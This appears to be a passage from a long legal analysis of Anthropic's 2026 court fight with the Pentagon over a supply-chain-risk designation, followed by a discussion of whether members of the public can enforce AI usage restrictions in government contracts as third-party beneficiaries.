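Under both statutes, the Secretary must determine that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth relied mainly on a four-page memorandum by Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the section 4713 determination until 19 March.

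### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

At the February meeting Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have kept Claude in service against Anthropic's wishes. The Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before its other work. Typically, a manufacturer with a backlog has to make the military's parts first. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities.

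The main dispute is whether the Act only gives the government's orders priority or also lets it dictate the terms of sale. The government could argue for the broader reading because the Act lets the President allocate services on the conditions he thinks appropriate. Claude Gov would be a convenient test case because the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the usage policy, so Anthropic could have supplied the same software without them.

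Anthropic could answer that the power to set priorities does not include the power to rewrite a contract. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic would say that its usage policy is one of those terms. The Pentagon might reply that the company had already loosened the policy for military customers, so the terms were negotiable.

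An order to retrain Claude to refuse fewer requests would be harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. Anthropic might also argue that forcing it to build a model that expresses values it rejects would violate its First Amendment right to free speech.

Hegseth chose exclusion instead, so neither court had to decide how far the Act goes. But the threat became evidence in the California case. Judge Rita Lin thought an official who considered Claude essential to national security was unlikely to believe its maker was a saboteur. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a military could worry about a supplier because it depends on it.

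### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Three days after Hegseth's post, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "political theater" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* and predicted that it would not last. They were partly right. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. In August she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims, although some agencies were not held liable because they had taken no final action.

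Her first finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

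The government argued that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. She also cited a filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If that was the real concern, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

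Lin's second finding was that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. She thought notice would have made a difference, because Michael's memorandum was based partly on a misunderstanding about Anthropic's access to deployed models that the company could easily have corrected. She cited the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Hesai*, issued nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to give such notice before labelling a company a "Chinese military company".

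She also held that the designation violated section 3252. In her reading, the statute is about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure either. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The statute also required Hegseth's letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, and they did not.

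In the district court, Lin accepted that the Pentagon "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and under her ruling agencies can still lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected the separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. She found his order unlawful because of its retaliatory purpose and the lack of notice.

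### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit had been sceptical of Anthropic's case since the spring. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

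In September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, a developer that can stop its model from performing a task poses the risk Congress described, even if it has a good reason to do so. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

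The majority also accepted two decisions that Lin had criticised in the parallel case. In its view, Hegseth did not need to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower measure, because he could reasonably prefer "a clean break". Anthropic had no chance to respond before the exclusion, but it responded afterwards, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court concluded that the lack of advance notice had therefore caused no harm under the statute. It also held that the need to act quickly satisfied the constitutional requirement.

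#### Speech or a contract term

The courts disagree most sharply over the government's motive. Both agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the court's argument, which depends on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an award in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic only after the company finally refused the any-lawful-use term.

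Amodei's statement of 26 February both publicly criticized the Pentagon and refused its term, so the timing of the government's response cannot show which of the two prompted it. The scope of the response is better evidence of motive. A refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a boot manufacturer or agencies with no military role should have to stop using it.

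But Lin reviewed those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which accounts for part of the difference between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition. The courts still disagree about how to interpret the events of February, since Lin found that the designation itself was retaliatory.

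### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. Congress listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that it also meant a subversive and deceptive act. The law's history also pointed to hostile actors who tamper with products in secret. She concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

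She also warned that a company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. She argued that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions was certain to be a source of manipulation.

Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better. Taken literally, the majority's definitions would cover ordinary software maintenance, since a company that removes an outdated feature is controlling its product and declining to allow a use of it. The majority's best answer is that a designation also requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security, and nobody would make that finding about a routine update. But this requirement protects vendors only to the extent that courts are willing to examine the finding, and CCIA notes that the majority called for "more deference" to the Pentagon on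 such questions.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described the threats it had in mind. The majority could respond that Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and that judges should give the change some effect. But the change concerns who may pose the risk, so it does not show what "manipulate" means.

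### Control over deployed models

The courts described Anthropic's control over Claude very differently. Lin focused on the copy of the model that the Pentagon was already using, which Anthropic could not alter or shut down. The government at first disputed this, and in a 17 March declaration Michael warned that Anthropic might change Claude or cut off access during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updated models, and by the summer the government said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a future version.

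Lin found little support for that fear either. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and the government offered no evidence that the tests run beforehand, which imitate real uses, would miss a corrupted model.

The D.C. Circuit focused on future versions of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and can adjust that training each time it builds a new model. The Pentagon could refuse an update, but it would then fall behind, and the majority wrote that it could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber".

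Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic had no control over the model in operation but a great deal over its successor. Testing reduces the resulting risk but may not remove it, because testers can try only a fraction of the requests a model will receive. At the oral argument in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

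The problem with this reasoning is that it applies to every AI developer. All of them train their next models, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black box. OpenAI runs its own classifiers, so it has more control over its Pentagon system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If "manipulate" covers any control over what a product does, it covers OpenAI's safety software too. OpenAI also has the power to deny a use, but it has avoided designation because the Pentagon accepted its terms.

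### Operational uncertainty and elected control

The government's case is stronger than Hegseth's and Trump's posts suggest. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. If a vendor reserves the right to object to lawful uses, the commander has to consider how the vendor will interpret its own limits, and a dispute over the word "mass" or "autonomous" could arise during the operation. Even if the vendor never interferes, officers may stop relying on the tool or spend time preparing a substitute.

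The Anthropic executive's comment about a military operation gave the Pentagon some reason to think the problem was real. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but an official could reasonably decide not to wait for a clearer warning. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is allied with the administration, and he filed a brief supporting the government.

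The democratic argument against letting a vendor set limits applies whether or not Claude is reliable. Voters elect the President, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress that writes the laws limiting what those forces may do, but they do not elect Anthropic's executives. If those executives can forbid a use that Congress permits, they are making military policy, and the public cannot remove them for making it badly. The objection holds even for someone who likes these limits, since another vendor could as easily forbid the use of its software to defend an ally.

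These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons for a designation, because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government's best answer is that Claude was inside products that other companies sold to the military, so the Pentagon could not remove it just by ending its own agreement with Anthropic. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that checking each contractor's use would cause delay and expense.

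The government also had a narrower option than exclusion. In June, a presidential memorandum barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's prior approval, a model that the military depends on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Such a rule addresses the fear of a sudden change without removing the vendor. It would not help with a refusal the developer trained into the model from the start, and it might restrict OpenAI's freedom to update its safety software.

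The government's later conduct also does not fit well with its stated fear. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government might trust a company to help find software flaws without trusting it to support combat, but it did not give Lin this explanation or any other.

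### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

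The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but a rehearing is more likely than usual because the question is important and the panel was divided. The section 4713 designation stays in force until the court acts.

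A victory might come too late for Anthropic to recover the work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI workload away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Constantin reported.

### The use restriction itself

Anthropic did not ask either court to enforce its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and neither court did. It did not claim that the Pentagon had used Claude for either purpose, and it sued under the Constitution and federal statutes, not for breach of contract. Lin protected the company from punishment for defending its restrictions in public, but she did not order the Pentagon to accept them or to keep buying Claude.

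Even if the Pentagon lost completely on rehearing, it could still insist on an any-lawful-use term and choose a vendor that agrees to it. But the designation affects whether vendors will enforce the restrictions they already have. Suppose the developer in the invented example can block bulk monitoring and announces that it will. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the agency's head could try to exclude the developer under section 4713, but would have to justify the exclusion on national security grounds. The reseller could then no longer use that model in its work for the agency. The developer would have 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, where it could not defend itself by showing that it had blocked the monitoring openly and in good faith.

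## Whether the people protected can sue as third-party beneficiaries

A vendor may decide not to enforce a use restriction if it could lose its federal business by doing so. In the invented example, the residents whose messages the agency monitors face no such risk and have more reason than the reseller to object. But they did not sign the contract between the reseller and the agency, so to enforce its ban on bulk monitoring they would have to show that they are its intended third-party beneficiaries. American courts rarely give members of the public that status under a government contract.

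### Intended and incidental beneficiaries

Courts usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Section 302 distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can enforce a promise, from incidental beneficiaries, who cannot. If a woman pays a builder to repair her father's roof, her father is an intended beneficiary because she meant the repair to benefit him. A neighbour whose house becomes easier to sell because of the repair is an incidental beneficiary.

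To be an intended beneficiary, an outsider must show that giving them a right to performance would carry out the contracting parties' intent. The outsider must also show either that performance would settle a debt owed to them, or that the promisee (the party who receives the promise) wanted them to benefit from it.

Section 313 applies the ordinary rules to government contracts unless they would contradict the policy behind the contract. But a company that promises the government it will serve the public is generally not liable in damages to members of the public unless the contract makes it liable. Nearly every government contract helps the public in some way, so without this limit a contractor that finished a road late might owe money to every delayed driver.

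A use restriction reverses these roles, because the agency makes the promise and the company receives it. Residents could therefore argue that the limit in section 313 does not apply to them. But courts have drawn a broader presumption from the section. In *Klamath Water Users Protective Association v. Patterson* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that people who benefit from a government contract are presumed to be incidental beneficiaries, and cannot enforce it unless there is clear evidence that the parties intended otherwise.

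### Irrigators, shareholders and a hose manufacturer

*Klamath* concerned a 1917 contract in which a power company agreed to build a dam in Oregon and transfer it to the United States in return for the right to operate it for 50 years. The two sides renewed the contract in 1956. In 1997 the federal Bureau of Reclamation issued a new plan for the water, which also had to meet the needs of endangered fish and Native American tribes. The power company's successor agreed to follow the plan, and farmers who irrigated their land with the water sued for breach of the 1956 contract.

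The Ninth Circuit did not let the farmers sue, even though they had good evidence. Nobody disputed that the dam helped the government meet its obligations to them. One article of the contract let the contracting officer raise the lake's minimum level to protect irrigation, and another barred the company from using water that irrigators needed. The court read both articles as preserving the government's control of the dam. It said the parties had "undoubtedly" made the contract with the irrigators in mind, but that letting them sue would "open the door" to everyone who benefited from the project. A government lawyer could similarly read a ban on monitoring as a term that lets the developer control its product and also happens to help residents.

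The Ninth Circuit also ruled against California farmers who bought water from a district with a federal contract, according to *Orff v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief defending that ruling. The farmers depended on the contract for their water but were not its intended beneficiaries.

The Federal Circuit requires the benefit to the third party to be direct. *Glass v. United States* (2001), like *Winstar*, arose from the savings and loan crisis. The shareholders of a mortgage company put its assets into a failing thrift after regulators agreed to let the thrift count about $6 million of goodwill as capital. When Congress changed the rules, the thrift failed, and the trial court awarded the shareholders $3.972 million. The Federal Circuit reversed the award because the shareholders stood to gain from the agreement only through their shares.

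The government's intention to benefit the third party also matters, and only some officials' intentions count as the government's. In *Flexfab, L.L.C. v. United States* (2005), the Defense Department bought air-duct hose from Capital City Pipes, which got it from Flexfab through another company. Flexfab would supply the hose only if the government paid into an escrow account that a bank held for Flexfab's benefit. A small business specialist at the buying agency allegedly promised to arrange this. A contracting officer changed the payment address to the bank's, but nobody had told her why. The government then paid Capital City electronically, Capital City became insolvent, and Flexfab never received the $452,031.60 it claimed.

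The Federal Circuit held that Flexfab could not sue. To sue, a third party must show that the contract's language or the surrounding circumstances put the contracting officer on notice that a term was meant to benefit it. The specialist's knowledge didn't count because he had no authority to bind the government.

### A supplier that won against the National Security Agency

In *D & H Distributing Company v. United States* (1997), a supplier that was not a party to a federal contract won the right to enforce it. The National Security Agency had ordered 343 hard disks from a contractor called CIM. D & H, which was to supply the disks, was reluctant to give CIM credit, so at CIM's request the agency's contracting officer amended the contract to make D & H and CIM joint payees. D & H delivered the disks and billed CIM $83,349. The agency then paid the full contract price to CIM alone, and CIM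 went out of business still owing D & H about $40,000.

The Federal Circuit held that D & H could sue the government for damages because the "entire purpose" of the payment clause was to protect D & H, and it sent the case back to the trial court. D & H had unusually clear evidence, since the contract named it, the contracting officer had approved the amendment, and the loss was an unpaid bill. An ordinary ban on monitoring does not name any individual, and a breach may cost the residents no money.

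Subcontractors without such a clause have continued to lose. In *RR Conner Aviation L.L.C. v. USA* (2024), a helicopter company sued over its work on a Forest Service restoration project, alleging that the government had told the National Forest Foundation to terminate the company's subcontract. The company argued that the government knew the foundation would pay subcontractors from federal money and was heavily involved in choosing and monitoring them. According to PubKGroup's *A Subcontractor Alleged It Was a Third-Party Beneficiary of the Prime Contract*, the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case because the company had no direct access to the government's payments and the contract expressed no intention to benefit subcontractors. The company appealed, but the two sides agreed to end the appeal in August 2025 (Federal Circuit order, *R&R Conner Aviation, L.L.C. v. United States*,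 2025).

A plaintiff who qualifies as a beneficiary can still lose. In *Fox Logistics and Construction Co. v. US* (2026), a subcontractor on an air base in Afghanistan sued the Air Force after the main contractor went bankrupt. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the government, and the Federal Circuit upheld that ruling in June 2026. Fox Logistics (2026) later told the Supreme Court that the appeals court had assumed the company was a beneficiary but found too little evidence of a breach. Residents would likewise have to prove what the agency did with the model, and they would probably have less evidence than a vendor.

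### Terms that repeat the law

A contract can name the people it benefits and still give them no right to sue. Drug manufacturers that want Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover their products must sign a standard agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement caps the prices they charge certain hospitals and clinics, many of which serve the poor. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several of these facilities, sued nine manufacturers for overcharging. The county relied on the agreements because the statute behind the price cap gave the facilities no right to sue.

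In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for the companies without dissent. The agreements had no negotiable terms and only repeated the companies' duties under the statute, so the county's claim was "in essence a suit to enforce the statute itself". Congress had given enforcement to the department, and the facilities could not avoid that choice by suing on the contract.

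*Astra* is a more serious problem for OpenAI's published terms than for the bans Anthropic wanted. If OpenAI's surveillance ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal, the government could argue that a citizen who sues on the contract is actually enforcing the surveillance laws. The citizen would need the contract only if those laws didn't allow the suit, and *Astra* suggests that in that case the contract wouldn't allow it either. The citizen could reply that OpenAI negotiated its terms, whereas the drug companies in *Astra* signed a standard form. Anthropic's ban would have covered lawful surveillance too, so a suit to enforce it would have rested on a duty found only in the contract.

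The same reasoning could weaken a safety clause that Congress required in every federal AI contract. Even if the Christian doctrine let the reseller enforce a clause that the contract omitted, residents probably could not enforce it unless Congress also gave them a right to sue.

### A resident's claim in the invented example

Suppose the agency's order incorporates the developer's licence, which forbids bulk monitoring of residents' messages. A resident called Maria learns that the agency ran her messages through the model, and she sues the United States.

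Maria can argue that the ban benefits her directly. Her privacy does not depend on the reseller's profits, so her claim avoids the problem in *Glass*. The government would answer that the developer wrote the ban to protect its own reputation. But a term can serve two purposes. The payment clause in *D & H* protected the supplier and also helped CIM get the disks it had promised to deliver.

It is harder to show that the promisee wanted to benefit her. The promisee is the reseller, because the agency made its promise to the reseller. The reseller just passed on the developer's standard licence and may never have thought about residents. The developer's reasons are better evidence of what the ban is for, but the developer is not a party to the contract. The reseller could largely solve this problem by stating in the order that the ban is there to protect residents' privacy.

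That sentence would also help satisfy *Flexfab*. If the ban appears only in a long licence that the order mentions by title, the contracting officer may never have read it. Maria could argue that the contract's language gave the officer notice, which *Flexfab* allows. But the officer may learn only that the vendor dislikes a certain use from a bare ban. If the licence is part of a GSA schedule, the court would also have to decide whether the knowledge of GSA's officer or the ordering agency's officer matters. Maria's case would be strongest if the officer who signed the order had discussed the ban with the reseller as a protection for residents.

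Under the Federal Circuit's rule, which the court repeated in *Flexfab*, the contract does not have to name Maria, but she must belong to a class that the parties clearly intended to benefit. The residents of one town would be a fairly definite class. If the agency operates nationally, "residents" could mean more than 300 million people, and a court might worry, as in *Klamath*, about letting all of them sue. A better definition would be people whose messages the agency has processed with the model. That class might still be large, but a court could identify its members from the agency's records.

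#### Contracts that disclaim third-party rights

Maria would probably lose if the contract expressly denied rights to outsiders. The Department of Justice's brief in *AG Route Seven P'ship v. United States*, another savings and loan case, quotes a typical disclaimer. The contract was for the "sole benefit" of the thrift and its federal insurer, and gave no one else "any legal or equitable right, remedy or claim". The thrift's shareholders sued and lost. The trial court relied on the disclaimer to reject their claim to be parties to the contract. It rejected their claim to be beneficiaries because they had not shown a direct benefit, but the government argued that the disclaimer also strongly supported that result.

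A vendor that wants members of the public to be able to enforce its use restriction should therefore check its standard terms for a disclaimer. Deleting the disclaimer would not be enough, because courts presume that members of the public are incidental beneficiaries even if the contract does not mention the subject. The vendor would need a clause that gives named people, or a defined class, the right to enforce the agency's promise. It could limit the clause to that promise so that the clause would not also let them sue the vendor.

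Such a clause might not work against the government. In *Astra*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether an agency may authorise outsiders to enforce its contracts. The agency would also have good reason to refuse the clause. If it promised $100 to each person monitored and the agency monitored 200,000 people, the agency would owe $20 million, more than the $12 million it pays for a year's service. A contracting officer may have no authority to accept a liability that large, particularly if nobody can estimate it in advance. A modest cap on the total would make the clause easier to accept but might leave each person with very little.

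#### The same test on OpenAI's terms

Members of the public would have a stronger initial case under OpenAI's Pentagon agreement than under the developer's licence in the example. The agreement's surveillance ban refers to American citizens and other U.S. persons, OpenAI itself is the promisee, and a senior Pentagon official negotiated the wording. A court could still ask whether the contracting officer who signed the agreement shared that official's understanding of the wording.

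But the protected class includes almost everyone in the country, and the published terms do not give them a right to sue. The two sides may have meant only to set rules for each other that happen to protect the public. The unpublished terms might also disclaim third-party rights. Based on the published wording, a court would probably treat Americans as incidental beneficiaries, though a term that names the people it protects gives them some argument that they can sue.

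#### Changes after signing

An incidental beneficiary also cannot stop the parties from removing the restriction. In *Klamath*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a declaration that the government and the power company could amend their contract without the irrigators' consent. The reseller in the example could likewise agree to delete the monitoring ban without asking residents. An intended beneficiary usually has more protection because, under the Restatement, the parties can lose their power to change a promise once the beneficiary has relied on it or sued to enforce it.

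### Proof that the surveillance happened

A resident who has the right to enforce the contract must also show that the breach injured her. Courts call both requirements "standing", which can make their decisions confusing. In *Flexfab*, standing meant the right to sue on someone else's contract. In surveillance cases, it usually means having a real injury that the government caused and that a court can remedy.

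The leading surveillance case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They believed the government would intercept their conversations with clients and sources, and some had paid to travel to meet those people in person. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they had no standing. They could not show that the government would intercept their communications, so the injury they feared was not "certainly impending". The Court also held that spending money to avoid a harm they could not prove was coming did not give them standing.

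Secret surveillance is hard to challenge under this rule, because people need evidence of it and the government usually holds that evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, later got evidence from a leaked court order, which showed that the government was collecting phone records from the group's own phone company. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the group therefore had standing to sue.

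In the invented example, the outcome would likewise depend on what Maria can prove. If a whistleblower gives her a log showing that the model processed her messages, she has evidence of a past intrusion, and *Clapper* should not bar her suit. If she knows only that the agency bought the model and holds many residents' messages, her case looks much more like *Clapper*. A developer that keeps usage records might have the evidence she needs, but its confidentiality duties could prevent it from telling her.

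The contract may also be secret. The government redacted much of OpenAI's agreement before releasing it, and citizens who cannot read a promise will struggle to prove that it exists. Secrecy also weakens the argument that the parties meant outsiders to have rights. The Ninth Circuit has said that one test for an intended beneficiary is whether that person could reasonably rely on the promise, and people cannot rely on a promise they have never seen. In *Astra*, the Supreme Court similarly thought that Congress would not have hidden drug prices from the clinics if it had expected them to sue over those prices. OpenAI published its main terms, which helps the public a little because people can at least read the ban and learn that it concerns them.

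### Which court, and for what remedy

A beneficiary has fewer procedures available than the contractor. In *Winter v. FloorPro, Inc* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that a subcontractor that was a third-party beneficiary could not take its claim to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, because the Contract Disputes Act reserves that procedure for contractors, according to FindLaw's summary of the case. Maria would therefore have to sue under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money.

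Unlike the reseller, she could not ask for a declaration that the ban covers the monitoring, so she would normally have to claim damages. But contract damages usually compensate financial loss, and courts rarely award them for distress. She might have a small claim if she had paid for a private messaging service after learning of the monitoring. Otherwise, she might win and receive only a token sum.

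### McQueen's argument about fake police accounts

*Platforms and Police Departments*, McQueen's article about Facebook, makes the most developed argument for letting people under surveillance sue on a technology company's terms. It argues that political activists could sue police who watch them through fake accounts. Police in Memphis, Tennessee, used an account in the name of "Bob Smith" to befriend activists online. A federal judge found in 2018 that the surveillance violated an old consent decree, but the activists received no compensation.

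McQueen argues that activists can sue police who breach Facebook's terms, because both parties to that contract intend to benefit groups that include activists. The police accept the terms when they open an account, and the terms require users to go by their real names. Facebook says this rule creates a safe environment where people can trust one another, so McQueen concludes that Facebook intends to benefit its other users. McQueen also reasons that the police intend to benefit the public, because governments make contracts for their citizens. Suing for breach would also let activists avoid qualified immunity, a defence that often protects officials from constitutional claims, because most states have consented to contract suits.

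The first part of this argument is fairly strong. The real-name rule protects users from deception by other users, and a fake police account is the kind of deception it is meant to prevent. Facebook told the Memphis police that the account violated its terms. McQueen acknowledges that the company also has a business reason for the rule, since advertisers want to reach real people, but a promise can serve both Facebook and its users.

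The part about the police is much weaker. McQueen cites section 313 of the Restatement for the point that the ordinary rules apply to government contracts, but does not address the section's stricter rule for members of the public. If every citizen were an intended beneficiary whenever the government made a contract to help the public, the irrigators in *Klamath* would have won easily. Under *Flexfab*, a federal court would also ask whether the officer who created the account had authority to make contracts, and a detective who clicks "accept" probably does not.

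Facebook's terms also state that they "do not confer any third-party beneficiary rights". McQueen argues that courts should refuse to enforce this disclaimer because the police lied about who they were, and terms that shield people from the consequences of lying are against public policy. But Facebook, the party the police deceived, wrote the disclaimer for all its users. McQueen concedes that the link between the lie and the disclaimer is indirect. A court could easily punish the deception another way and leave the disclaimer in place.

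McQueen's alternative proposal, that Facebook remove the disclaimer, is more practical because federal law already protects Facebook from most claims over what its users post. An AI developer could do the same with its own terms, but it may not have the same legal protection and would need to write the clause so that outsiders could sue only the customer. Activists would also find it easier to prove a breach than Maria would, because they could show that "Bob Smith" had befriended them, whereas a model that reads messages on an agency's servers leaves no trace for the sender to find.

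### State and local customers

State contract law, which varies, would usually govern a city police department's purchase of an AI model. McQueen notes that courts disagree about whether both parties must intend to benefit the outsider. If a state considers only the intent of the promisee, here the vendor, that intent could be enough even if the city's purchasing officer never thought about residents. In 1918, New York's highest court included contracts that protect a government's inhabitants among the cases in which outsiders could sue.

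California's leading case, *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), reached the opposite result. Several companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed people from a poor part of East Los Angeles. Residents who qualified for the jobs sued when the companies failed to provide them. The California Supreme Court held that the residents were only incidental beneficiaries and so could not sue, even though the programme was meant to help people like them. The court reasoned that the government aimed to improve the neighbourhood as a whole, and that the contracts had their own dispute procedure and limited what the companies would owe if they failed. Three of the seven judges dissented.

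*Martinez* would make a monitoring claim in California difficult but not hopeless. The companies in that case had promised the government that they would provide jobs, while a city that accepts a use restriction promises not to act against its own residents in a certain way. A resident could argue that a ban on reading people's messages protects each of those people and is not just a way to improve the city. The city would reply that the vendor could have given residents a right to sue and did not.

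State courts may also be more open to these claims for reasons unrelated to contract law. *Clapper* interprets the federal Constitution's limits on federal courts, and state courts can set their own rules on who has suffered enough harm to sue. Some may also be able to order a city to stop a breach. A resident would have to check each of these points under their state's law, and also whether the state has waived its immunity for this type of claim.

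### The United Kingdom

Outsiders can sue more easily under the law of England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a person outside a contract can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them, unless in the second case the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. The contract must identify the person by name, by description or as a member of a class. If a British agency promised a vendor not to monitor residents' messages in bulk, a resident could argue that the promise named a class and was meant to benefit it. The resident would not have to overcome a special presumption against claims by members of the public. But the parties can exclude the Act, and commercial contracts often do so with a standard sentence. A resident who won against a central government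 department would normally get a declaration or damages instead of an injunction, because courts generally cannot grant injunctions against the Crown in contract cases.

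## Other ways for the public to enforce limits

If Maria, the resident in the invented example, cannot enforce the ban on bulk monitoring as a third-party beneficiary, she can look for a legal duty outside the contract. She might sue the agency for breaking the law, ask an advocacy group to enforce a court order it has already won, or complain to officials who oversee the agency. But most of these are ways to enforce public law, so they cannot stop a use that only the contract forbids.

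### Suits under the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act

Maria could argue that the agency violated the Fourth Amendment by searching her messages without a warrant, or the First Amendment by monitoring her because of her politics. She could also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if a final agency decision to monitor residents broke a statute or binding regulation. In either case, a district court could order the agency to stop, which the Court of Federal Claims could not do for the reseller.

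However, she would have to prove that the monitoring was illegal, and a breach of contract does not prove that. If her complaint relied on the developer's licence, the government would argue that she was really trying to enforce a contract, which district courts generally cannot do against a federal agency.

Much of what a vendor might want to forbid is arguably legal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology listed the gaps in the law in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when an agency demands certain records from a phone or internet company, but it does not cover purchases from data brokers. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff intentionally collect "publicly available" information about Americans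 if they reasonably believe that a department function needs it. The Pentagon counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

Maria's best constitutional precedent would be *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on seven days of a phone's location records. She could argue that a model can make purchased data just as revealing as those records. But the Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow decision, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that a data broker can consent to a sale on its own. Maria would no longer need the contract if she won this argument, because the monitoring would be illegal, but if she lost, the contract might be the only thing forbidding it.

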